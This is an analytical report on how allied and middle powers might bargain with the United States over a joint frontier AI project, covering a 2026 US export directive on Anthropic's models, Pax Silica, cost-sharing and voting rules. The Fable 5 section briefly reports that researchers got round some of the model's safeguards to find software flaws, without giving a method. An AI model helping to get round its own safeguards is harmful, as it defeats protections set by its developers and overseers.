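Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are all in something like the supplier's position. The United States has defence treaties with Japan and South Korea and stations troops in both, and it arms Taiwan without a treaty. Each also holds a chokepoint: photoresist in Japan, memory in South Korea and fabrication in Taiwan. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, notes that all three have accepted a significant share of Washington's conditions on chip exports. After direct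 American pressure, South Korean firms limited their memory sales to China and upgrades to their Chinese plants. The model would predict this, but the Dutch accepted similar conditions without American officials mentioning defence, so the pattern doesn't show that protection was the reason.

Leaving would harm the United States too. Its bases in Japan and South Korea serve its own aims towards China, and an attack on Taiwan would endanger the factories that make most of the world's leading-edge chips. A threat to withdraw completely therefore ranks near the bottom of the table, and Japan, the base for much of the American military presence in Asia, has the least reason to believe it. Taiwan's chip industry gives it strong leverage against such a threat today, but that leverage will weaken as the factories in Phoenix open, because the more chips the United States can make at home, the less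 it would lose by leaving Taiwan undefended.

Smaller threats are more useful to Washington. It could move some troops, charge more for their upkeep or deliver weapons late without doing itself much harm, and an ally that cannot tell whether worse will follow might be frightened. Protection probably matters most before talks begin, because it limits what these three governments dare to ask for.

An ally can also increase what the leader would lose by withdrawing. Suppose the leader would lose 10 by withdrawing from a country, but 30 once the project's largest data centre stood there. In the table, this moves the supplier from 10 back up to 20, even if the data centre earns the supplier nothing. Japan or South Korea could therefore gain security as well as income from hosting part of a joint project. The leader has an interest in keeping its losses from withdrawal low, and may refuse to put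 its most valuable chips within reach of Chinese or North Korean missiles.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

For almost three weeks in June 2026, nobody outside the United States could use the leading American AI models. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. It released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security holes under a programme called Project Glasswing.

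Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order, which arrived on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Dasgupta's *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (2026) identifies the legal basis as the Export Administration Regulations, which Washington had also used to restrict chipmaking equipment.

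| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals; Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 15–17 June | Leaders of the G7 countries discuss access for "trusted partners" at their summit in Evian, France |
| 25 June | Thirty-five countries sign an American-led declaration on AI |
| 26 June | Washington lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
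| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The US government had learnt of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Neither side mentions any demand on an ally. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the United States would cut off access to extract concessions from its allies, but it shows that the United States can do so within hours and will accept some harm to American users.

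The allies lost different kinds of access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union had just spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, and lost the offer within days. A Reuters report in Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), says that before the order Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. These organisations could still use Anthropic's older models, but no longer the best one.

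Allied governments mostly protested and asked for exceptions. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures must not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused. The reported answer was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. However, the prime minister's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*. Whichever account is right, the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American.

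At the summit, several delegations raised the "trusted partners" idea with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The partners might have been countries or companies, so Washington could have chosen among firms within an allied country. President Macron warned that France would not buy American models if someone could simply "flip the switch" overnight. More than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter against the controls, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. No government appears to have threatened to hold back chips, lithography machines or anything else it supplies.

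The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and government researchers tested it. Anthropic also offered American agencies earlier access to its future models, along with staff and computing power for joint testing. Anthropic, an American company, made these concessions to its own government, and the allies got their access back on terms they had no part in setting. The allies' protests may have helped, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor Lutnick's statement, as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, mentions them.

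A cut-off does cost the leader something. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. The immediate loss was small. DW puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $47 billion a year, or about $2.4 billion over the 19-day cut-off, and the company kept selling its older models throughout. The larger risk is that foreign customers will stop relying on American models, which would take much longer to show.

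According to Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the episode somewhat encouraging because Anthropic had been unable to block only foreigners. Washington will hesitate if it must cut off Americans too. But this protects only users of a mass-market product. Mythos 5 had a short list of vetted customers, and Washington managed to discriminate between them within two weeks. A company could also learn to check users' nationality before the next order. Martin also warned that Washington could use its control over access as leverage.

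The Commerce Department can still withdraw access whenever it chooses, as Axios reported in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In August the British government was assessing how much losing new American models would cost the economy. In September Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that Washington had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them. This weakens the case for trusted inspection as a British contribution to a joint project, because an inspector needs access to the models and the United States controls access to American ones.

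### Pax Silica

While the controls were still in force, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure the supply chain behind AI. The State Department had launched it at a summit in Washington on 11 December 2025. Elcano's analysis lists nine members at that stage: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Australia. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were guests.

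By 25 June 2026 membership had grown from nine to 21, according to The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. All nine remain, and the newcomers are Argentina, Costa Rica, the European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Kazakhstan, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar and Sweden. Taiwan, Canada and France are not on the newspaper's list. A wider group of 35 countries signed the declaration on AI that day. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, summed up the declaration's message as approaching AI through opportunity instead of restriction.

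Members promise very little. Elcano describes the founding declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that neither creates nor changes any policy. The practical benefits include Pax Pass, a planned scheme to speed high-value AI goods through Panama by checking them in advance, and an investors' consortium announced in March. Neither Elcano nor The National describes a vote, a veto or a shared budget. A member can raise a concern in meetings, but the United States convenes the partnership, and Elcano expects it to set the rules for finance and trade as well.

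Membership may offer a better place in the queue for supplies. Elcano distinguishes allies, who help to build the supply chain, from clients, who buy from it on ordinary commercial terms, and expects allies to come first in a disruption. In June, an early test of whether this priority would extend to AI models, the order made no exception for Britain, Japan or South Korea, though all three were members. A State Department representative told The National that there was no contradiction between American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies. Pax Silica concerns minerals, chips and shipping more than models, so this isn't an entirely fair test of Elcano's view. But the allies were offering cooperation on those goods while they were losing access to models, and there is no sign that they made their cooperation conditional on access.

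Elcano also thought that new restrictions on chips and models were becoming less likely, because the big technology companies had gained influence over policy and would not give up foreign markets. The June order contradicted this, but its quick reversal fits Elcano's view better, since the company had strong commercial reasons to settle.

A.J. Bhadelia, head of government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, has described the governments' approach similarly, telling Axios that they have decided to be part of Pax Silica, work with American technology where they can and "build around what we can't". This makes sense for each country separately, because a government that joins gets the shipping scheme and some goodwill, and would gain little by staying out alone.

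### The case for a bloc

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued in a speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that middle powers should act together, because those that deal with a dominant state one at a time negotiate from weakness and end up competing to be the most accommodating. According to The Edge Singapore, he has in mind a coalition in which the United Kingdom, Canada, European countries, South Korea and Japan share computing resources. After the June order, Carney said that relying too much on certain AI models leaves countries vulnerable.

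Forming a bloc most helps partners that the leader could replace one by one. Two interchangeable hosts doubled their joint share by merging, and countries offering money or inspections could expect a similar gain. Essential suppliers, however, lose by merging. Three essential suppliers that negotiate separately with a leader each get a quarter of the project's value. If they merge, the bloc and the leader each get half, so each supplier's share falls to just under 17%. The suppliers of Dutch lithography, Japanese photoresist and Korean memory therefore get more by keeping three separate vetoes than by combining them into one.

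That result assumes that each supplier can refuse without suffering for it, which a leader's threats are meant to prevent. Suppose the leader makes a demand worth 15 to it and promises to punish any supplier that refuses. If one supplier stopped deliveries on its own, the leader would lose 8, which is too little to deter it. If three suppliers agreed that all would stop when the leader punished any one of them, the leader would stand to lose 24. The suppliers would be making the same kind of joint threat that the hegemon makes. But two of the three would have to give up their own sales over a dispute that wasn't theirs, and the leader may reasonably doubt that they would. Essential suppliers might therefore do best to bargain separately over their shares and support each other only against retaliation.

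The leader's best reply to a bloc is to buy off its members one by one. Suppose it needs two of three possible hosts, and having two is worth 90 to it. If the hosts negotiate together, they win half of that, 45, or 15 each. The leader then offers 20 each to the first two to sign separate deals. Both gain 5, the leader pays 40 instead of 45, and the third host gets nothing. The third host can then offer to replace one of the others for less than 20, and if the bidding continues, all three end up with little more than their costs.

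A penalty for leaving the bloc could stop this at the first step. If a host that left lost 7.5, through a fine or exclusion from shared computing power, the leader would have to offer each of the two hosts more than 22.5, and would give up more than if it dealt with the whole bloc. But the penalty only works if the members trust each other. A host that expects the other two to sign would get nothing by staying, so it would accept far less than 22.5, and nobody would be left in the bloc to collect the fine.

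Washington already deals with its allies in this way. Chatham House says the Trump administration prefers bilateral partnerships, often with AI companies as parties, and mentions data centre projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. Elcano notes that Washington brought the Netherlands into Pax Silica while the European Union was still a guest, and that the American National Security Strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage. India's case shows how attractive separate membership can be. India had been signing technology agreements with Washington for two years and was shocked to be excluded at Pax Silica's launch, but it became a member within about six months.

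The "trusted partners" scheme discussed at the G7 would have worked the same way, giving each ally a reason to seek its own place on the list. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wanted something closer to joint rules. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for science and technology, told Axios that partners should take part in the process so that they apply similar controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". But he was asking only on behalf of trusted and strategic partners, a group in which the UAE expects to be included.

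The European Union is best placed to resist such offers, because its members have already given up the power to make separate trade deals. It can threaten to restrict access to a market of about 450 million people, which an American AI company would take more seriously than a boycott by France alone. European governments negotiated together over Intelsat in the 1960s. But the Dutch government still issues the licences for ASML's machines, and each member is responsible for its own defence, so the Union cannot use its strongest chokepoint without the consent of one small country that Washington can approach directly. Elcano counts 27 separate industrial policies for chips, with governments competing to attract the same factories.

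Europeans also disagree about what a bloc should ask for. After the shutdown, the machine learning researcher Gitta Kutyniok called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos, and wanted it to secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

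Röttger's plan would be cheaper and could start sooner, but it would leave Europe buying a service that Washington had just shown it could cut off. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey its own government, so the threat of trade measures would have to persuade Washington. Kutyniok's plan would give Europe something to fall back on, but a project without the United States would take years, and the United States could meanwhile draw its members away one by one. The two plans work better together, since a trade threat is more persuasive from a bloc that has an alternative.

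The one thing the European Union has so far refused to bargain over is its legislation. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Axios that the Union's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". He said this while preparing a dialogue with Washington on AI models, chips and cybersecurity, and while hoping to regain Europe's lost access to Mythos. If the dialogue covers all three subjects, the Union could make its help with the chip supply chain conditional on access to models, which it did not do in June.

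### What happens when AI agents form coalitions

No middle-power AI bloc has yet had to withstand a series of separate offers, so the direct evidence is thin. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) instead let 13 AI agents form coalitions, with each agent playing a party affected by the American chip controls of October 2022. The parties included governments, such as the United States, China and India, and companies, such as Nvidia and TSMC, while a single agent represented the Dutch, Japanese and Korean toolmakers. Each agent worked from a record of what its party had said and done.

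The agents first argued about the controls for ten rounds. They changed position in 1 of 370 cases when one language model ran the simulation, and in 13 of 390 when the other did. In these debates, commercial interests mattered more than nationality, as chipmakers on both sides wanted looser limits.

In a second exercise, each agent named the move it would make alone and then proposed joint actions to others, who could accept, reject or make a counter-offer. Over six rounds the agents committed to 77 coalitions, none of which joined an American party with a Chinese one. One camp planned factories and packaging lines that would exclude China, and a rival camp planned a Chinese chip fund of $50 billion. When Le and colleagues then told every agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions joined American and Chinese parties. These deals covered older chips, a truce on trade retaliation and a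 class of weaker chips that both sides would verify, but left out the most advanced technology.

Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction. The simulation shows that agents built from public records will not cross the line unless told to, and that they can come up with plausible deals when they are. It does not show how often real governments would do either. The language models were also trained on text up to about 2024, long after the controls came in, so they may have reproduced the alignments described in that text.

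In the simulation, the agents for Taiwan, India, the European Union and the toolmakers joined the Western camp instead of forming one of their own, which matches what happened with Pax Silica. But the agents had nothing real to lose, and nobody offered them separate payments to leave a coalition, so the simulation left out the main danger to a middle-power bloc.

The method is also unreliable at predicting what form cooperation will take. In another case, about a pilot scheme to give American researchers computing power, the agents for Nvidia and Microsoft each picked the other as a partner. Nvidia contributed $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, but they were two of six firms that made separate commitments to the same federal programme, and they had no deal with each other. Splitting the work among agents did not improve the forecasts either. When Le and colleagues tested whether their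 system could identify which parties a policy would help or harm, a single model that saw the whole case scored 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.65 for separate agents and 0.70 for agents that talked to each other for three rounds.

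## How costs are shared and contributions priced

The partners have to turn their bargain into a budget. Governments seldom divide a project's value directly, because nobody knows in advance what it will be worth. Instead, they agree on who pays what, then tie the benefits they want, such as contracts, technology or computing time, to those payments. A partner in a strong bargaining position can therefore get a poor deal if the cost-sharing formula gives it no credit for whatever gives it that position.

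### Four ways to split the bill

| Project | What each partner pays | What the payment buys |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | A share in line with national income; Germany pays about a fifth, Britain about 15% | Membership |
| ITER, a fusion reactor in France | Fixed shares of construction: the EU 45.5%, six other members 9.1% each | All the results, for every member |
| F-35 fighter | A tier: Britain paid about $2 billion towards development, Italy $1 billion, the Netherlands $800 million, and five others $110–195 million each | Influence on the design, access to technology, and a place in the delivery queue |
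| European Space Agency (ESA) | National income for core activities, and a freely chosen sum for the rest; members pledged €22.1 billion in November 2025 | Contracts for the country's own industry |

CERN's rule bases contributions on ability to pay, which makes it easy to defend in parliament, but it ignores what else a country brings. If the nine founders of MacAskill's project followed this rule, with 2025 GDP as an approximation, the United States would pay about 60%, Germany 9% and the Netherlands 2.5%. The Dutch share would be small, but the Netherlands would get no credit for ASML, on which the project's chips depend. Non-members negotiate with CERN case by case. The United States never joined, but it contributed $531 million in equipment, work and purchases to the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors so that American physicists could take part.

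ITER's members deliver about 90% of their shares as finished components, such as magnets and sections of the reactor vessel. These are in-kind contributions, meaning goods, staff or services instead of cash. To add up these contributions, the members gave each component a value in "ITER units of account", each worth $1,000 at 1989 prices. A member receives the agreed credit whatever the part ends up costing. The American government first expected to spend about $1.1 billion on its contribution, and by 2014 its estimate had risen to about $4 billion, but its share of the project was still one eleventh.

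Paying in components lets members spend the money at home and learn from the work, so several of them want the same interesting parts. Six of ITER's seven members made superconducting cable for one set of magnets. The parts also have to fit together, and in 2022 ITER found that the edges of the first vessel sections were too uneven to weld without repairs. This contributed to a new schedule in 2024 that added about €5 billion to the cost and set the start of research for 2034.

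Much of the bargaining over ITER took place outside the cost-sharing formula. Japan wanted to host the reactor but gave way to France in 2005, after the European Union offered Japan about a fifth of the staff posts for a tenth of the cost, support for a Japanese director-general, and money for research facilities in Japan. These concessions did not change Japan's formal share.

The European Space Agency (ESA) awards contracts to each country's firms roughly in proportion to what the country contributes. It divides the country's share of contracts by its share of contributions and aims for a result close to 1. This lets a government tell voters that most of the money goes to domestic firms. But ESA sometimes has to spread work among more firms than the job needs, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended that it drop the rule. The rule would also be hard to apply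 to frontier AI, because a member without a chip industry could win some of the construction work but none of the chip orders that would take up much of the budget.

In the F-35 programme, companies in the partner countries had to compete for work and were not promised a share of it. British firms did well enough to make about 15% of each aircraft by value, although Britain paid only about a tenth of the planned development cost. Even Britain, the only partner in the top tier, had to threaten to pull out in 2006 before Washington agreed to share what British forces needed to operate and upgrade the aircraft independently. An AI project could sell tiers of access to its models in the same way. Buyers would want to know what happens if the leading state later changes its mind, as it did with Fable 5.

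### The price of an essential input

All four rules count contributions in money or its equivalent, as did Intelsat's rule, which tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites. Such rules work badly for an input that is inexpensive but essential to the project.

Suppose a project costs 60 and produces 160, a surplus of 100. One supplier provides an essential input that costs 1.8, or 3% of the budget. If the partners share the proceeds in proportion to what they paid, the supplier receives 3% of 160, or 4.8, a gain of 3 after its costs. In the earlier bargaining example, the supplier got 20 out of 100 and had a fallback of 10. With that fallback, it would refuse to join for a gain of 3, and the partners would lose a project that could have benefited them all.

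The partners could fix this by crediting the input at more than it cost. To leave the supplier with 20 after costs, they would have to credit the input at about 9.2, roughly five times its cost. The supplier would then hold 13.6% of all the credits and receive 21.8. If an auditor asked where the 9.2 came from, the partners could truthfully say only that they had negotiated it.

The market price is easier to justify, and for some inputs it already reflects considerable bargaining power. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying production costs. ASML kept about 51 cents across all its products in 2024, despite its monopoly on EUV machines. A company that sells to the same few customers for decades may have good reasons to charge less than it could, so the price of its machines is a poor measure of what its government could ask for.

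A contribution could also be priced at the loss the other partners would suffer if its supplier left. This measures the right thing, but it cannot be used for every partner at once. If four partners are all essential to a project worth 100, each could claim the full 100, for a total of 400. The Shapley value gives each of them 25. If one government demands credit for the full loss its departure would cause, the other three have grounds to demand the same.

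Fixing credits in advance, as ITER does, would cause a further problem in AI because computing gets cheaper. If the price of a given amount of compute fell by 30% a year, a partner that delivered its chips three years late would spend only about a third of the value credited to it. The rule would reward delay, which is expensive in such a project. Partners would have to reduce the credits for later deliveries and agree on how fast they should fall.

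Governments will probably keep the accounts simple and make up the difference with other concessions, as Japan and the European Union did at ITER. The Netherlands, for example, might pay 2.5% of the costs and ask for a veto or guaranteed access to the models. Those concessions have value only while the other partners honour them, whereas a higher credited price for its contribution pays out with the first distribution of the proceeds.

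### Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme

Turkey's participation in the F-35 programme was a test of whether supplying components protects a partner. Turkey joined in the lowest tier in 2002 and planned to buy 100 aircraft. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts, including fuselage sections, landing gear pieces and a cockpit display, and expected to earn about $9 billion over the life of the programme.

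Turkey also bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. The United States feared that the system's radar, operating near F-35s, would help Russia learn how to detect them, and offered American Patriot missiles instead. Turkey went ahead with the purchase, and the first S-400 equipment arrived on 12 July 2019. Five days later the White House announced that Turkey was out of the F-35 programme. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion but never received its aircraft.

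Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of procurement, estimated that moving the Turkish work elsewhere would cost between $500 million and $600 million. That is less than $200,000 for each of the more than 3,000 aircraft the partners planned to build, or about a quarter of one per cent of the price of the basic model. In 2020 American auditors found that the replacement suppliers of 15 components could not yet make them fast enough. The Pentagon had wanted to stop buying from Turkey by March 2020, but it took Turkish parts until 2022 to keep the production line running. Turkish companies therefore received about two more years of orders, though their role as suppliers did not help Turkey keep its membership.

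Comparing $9 billion with $600 million exaggerates how lopsided the outcome was. The $9 billion was revenue, and at a profit margin of 10% Turkish firms would have lost about $900 million, not much more than the $600 million the United States spent. Turkey's larger loss was the aircraft, which it could not replace with an equivalent. The dispute was also about military secrets, so the United States might well have been willing to spend much more.

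Turkish factories worked from designs that belonged to the American contractors. Another factory could make the same part once it had the drawings, the tools and some practice, so making about 900 parts gave Turkey little protection. ASML owns its designs, and nobody else could make its machines even with the drawings. A partner that wants security from its contribution to an AI project should therefore be wary of work that the leader has specified in detail, such as assembling servers or building data centre halls.

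### The French, German and Spanish fighter

France had a much stronger position in its own fighter project, because its aircraft maker Dassault could design a whole aircraft. In 2017 France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which was to produce a fighter by about 2040, drones to fly alongside it, and a "combat cloud" connecting them. The system would cost more than €100 billion.

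The two governments agreed on 13 July 2017 to divide responsibilities equally under French leadership. SLDinfo's *From Fighter to Cloud* (2026) quotes Jean-Pierre Maulny of the French think tank IRIS, who blames the later failure mainly on that decision because nobody asked whether the arrangement could work. He thinks Dassault should have received a larger share of the fighter to match its greater expertise.

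In 2019 Dassault and Airbus agreed that Dassault would lead on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and the cloud. Spain joined the same year, and France, Germany and Spain were each to pay a third of the cost and receive a third of the work. Airbus represented both German and Spanish industry, so it held two thirds of the votes on the fighter that Dassault was supposed to lead, as EurAsian Times' *6th-Gen Franco-German-Spanish FCAS Fighter’s Timeline Could Run Into 2050* explains. Dassault's share of the votes fell to a third, although its expertise had not changed.

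Leading the fighter project gave Dassault little power under these rules. SLDinfo's *How to Manage the New Fighter Project* describes Dassault negotiating with Airbus's German and Spanish units over which subcontractor should do which job, a process that Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, called "permanent negotiation". Defense Mirror's *France Wants 80 Percent Share in Franco-German FCAS Fighter Project* covered a report in July 2025 that France wanted 80 percent of the work. By early 2026 Trappier's stated demand was narrower. According to SLDinfo's *Coalition of the Unwilling*, Dassault accepted that equal funding meant equal work but insisted on choosing the subcontractors. The dispute was now about who controlled the shares rather than their size, and a cost-sharing formula cannot settle that.

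Both sides had something to gain from a deal. RUSI's *FCAS*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that France can develop an airframe and engine but is short of money, while Germany has a growing budget but has not developed a fighter of its own since 1945. Trappier told French lawmakers in April 2025 that Dassault largely had the skills to build the aircraft alone, according to DGAP's *How FCAS Can Move Forward*. In March 2026 he put the price at under €50 billion, according to Up in the Sky's *FCAS zonder Airbus?* (2026). A third of €100 billion is about €33 billion, so the French state might have saved up to €17 billion by staying in. This comparison is rough because the €100 billion also covered drones and the cloud, and Trappier had an incentive to quote a low figure.

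The savings from a joint fighter jet would have gone to the French treasury, while Dassault would have given up control and shared its know-how. Going it alone was therefore a better option for Dassault than for the French government. Tamsut's *Germany, France scrap joint fighter jet program* (2026) lists access to intellectual property among the main points of conflict, along with control of the next phase and the two countries' different needs. France wanted an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither, so a shared design was worth less to both countries than the cost figures suggest. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) concludes that governments have few ways to influence a company that prefers to go it alone.

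An AI project would face the same difficulty, since private companies hold most of the knowledge about training frontier models. Governments could agree on equal shares and then find that the company they had chosen to lead the work does not want to reveal its methods to a foreign competitor. The FCAS partners postponed this problem. In 2022 they needed top political leaders to intervene to settle work shares and access to each other's existing technology, and in 2025 neither company submitted the bid required for the next phase.

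In early June 2026 Chancellor Merz and President Macron agreed to end the joint fighter project. Macron confirmed in July that joint work on the aircraft and its engine had stopped and that the combat cloud would continue, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*. France is now developing its own fighter. At a parliamentary hearing in Berlin on 9 November, German defence minister Boris Pistorius blamed the companies but also said the founders had paid too much attention to the "ideological superstructure" and too little to contracts and organisation.

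Germany expects to choose its next step by the end of March 2027. It could join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are building a fighter for 2035, or start a project with other partners, most likely Sweden. dpa-AFX's *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026) reports that Pistorius has ruled out a solo project because he considers it beyond German industry. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Germany cooperation within GCAP in October. Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026) reports that Merz and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, agreed on 30 November to have their defence ministers take up the question with industry.

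Joining a project late can put a country's industry at a disadvantage. Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar qué hace con* (2026) describes a report in which German officials lean towards a new project, because the members of the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) have already divided the work and German industry would suffer as the last to arrive. But a new project would deliver its aircraft several years later than GCAP. RUSI doubts that German industry would accept less than an equal share of GCAP, and thinks that reopening the existing agreements would threaten the programme. GCAP also has trouble with funding, however, which gives a rich latecomer some bargaining power. Spain, which shares Airbus with Germany, has less choice and is waiting for Berlin to decide.

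A government that waits to see whether a joint AI project succeeds before joining could end up in Germany's current position. The founders would already have assigned the sites and contracts, so any share for the newcomer would have to come out of somebody else's.

### Europe's shared supercomputers and AI gigafactories

The EuroHPC joint undertaking, through which the European Union and participating states buy supercomputers together, is the nearest existing case in AI. The Union paid half of the €500 million cost of Jupiter, the German machine, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* extended the system to the planned AI gigafactories and calls for private investors to pay most of the cost.

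| Who | What they pay | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment | The same percentage of the computing time |
| Participating states | Together, at least as much as the Union | Time in proportion to what each paid |
| Consortium of companies and other investors | The rest of the equipment, the buildings and the running costs | The remaining time, and day-to-day management |

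The Union can also pay by committing in advance to buy computing time of the same value. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites the European Commission's estimate that each site needs at least €4–5 billion. If a site costs €4 billion, including €2.5 billion for computing equipment, the Union pays €425 million and the host state matches it. Together they cover 21% of the total investment and receive 34% of the computing time, while the consortium pays for everything else, including the electricity. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that firms that were expected to benefit are questioning whether to take part, partly because the public money covers only the chips.

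Only an EU member state can host a gigafactory, and it must promise its share of the money before the call for bids opens. A consortium may split its site between countries as long as at least one location reaches full scale. Telia and Nokia are leading such a bid, with facilities in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. Eighteen states have joined the scheme to buy computing time, and there is money for at most seven sites. The potential hosts are interchangeable, like those that earned little in the earlier example, and they have to pay to take part.

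Voting rules vary by decision. When the governing board adopts the programme, opens a call or selects a consortium, the Union holds half the votes and the member states hold the other half. A decision needs the agreement of the Union and of at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of their combined population. The Union can therefore block any of these decisions, but no single state can. Countries that put no money into a site still vote on its location.

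When a decision concerns the public body that oversees a particular gigafactory, each state's votes are proportional to what it has committed to that site. A proposal needs 75% of all votes, including those of absent members, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. The oversight body includes the Commission and the states that paid. The consortium needs the body's approval before changing ownership, moving critical assets out of the Union, altering the site's strategic purpose, or giving access to foreign organisations that raise security concerns. Otherwise, the consortium runs the site as it chooses.

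The EuroHPC rules give limited credit for in-kind contributions. A state may give the joint undertaking time on its own supercomputer or gigafactory, for instance to help a start-up train a model, but the regulation does not count this as a contribution. Abecassis and colleagues hope that middle powers will pool their existing machines, but a country that did so under these rules would receive neither votes nor computing time in return.

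Countries outside the Union have an even weaker position. Before adopting the regulation, the Council of the EU (2025) tightened the limits on outside companies to protect the Union's security and strategic assets. A country such as Canada could sign a cooperation agreement that let its companies join a consortium and use the machines, but it could not host a site or vote on which bids to accept. If the Union built its frontier project on these rules, Canada and Australia would have to renegotiate them to become the founding members that Leicht has in mind.

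The Commission opened the call for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. It hopes for €10 billion in public money and €20 billion from investors, but Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the sum already committed at about €1 billion. According to Fakti.bg, the other €4 billion of the Union's promised €5 billion depends on a 2028–2034 budget that governments have not yet agreed. Bidders object to having to divide their computing equally between training and running models, because they estimate that customers want about 30% for training. According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, the Commission has extended the deadline for one group of bids, which includes Spain's, to 30 December, and expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

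These formulas leave out the most important suppliers, the chipmakers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that the winning consortia can get chips. The companies will sell at prices that suit them, without contributing to the costs or needing a vote. If Washington restricted their exports, as it restricted Fable 5, the gigafactories' public owners would have votes over facilities without chips.

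## Votes and vetoes

Governments that pay for a joint project usually expect votes in return, as the states that fund Europe's AI gigafactories do. The power those votes give depends on the voting rule. If decisions must be unanimous, a country with 1% of the votes can block any of them, whereas under simple majority voting a country with 49% cannot block any on its own.

### How joint bodies decide

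| Rule | When a proposal passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member agrees, or at least none objects | NATO |
| One state, one vote | More than half of the members agree | CERN, for most decisions |
| Weighted voting | Members with more than half of the votes agree | World Bank, for most decisions |
| Supermajority | Members with some larger fraction of the votes agree | International Monetary Fund (IMF), 85% for changes to members' quotas |
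| Double majority | Two separate counts both succeed, such as one of states and one of population | Council of the European Union |

Stricter voting rules make it harder for a majority to impose a decision on the rest, but also harder to decide anything. They can also turn a modest share of the votes into a veto. The United States has about 16% of the votes at the IMF, which makes it the only member that can block, by itself, a decision that requires 85%. Many organisations set a lower threshold for routine business and a higher one for money, security and changes to the founding treaty.

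### A share of votes is not a share of power

Suppose three countries have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs more than half. The countries with 49 votes and 1 vote cannot pass a proposal together, because they have only 50 votes between them, but either can pass one with the country that has 50. The country with 49 votes is therefore in the same position as the country with 1.

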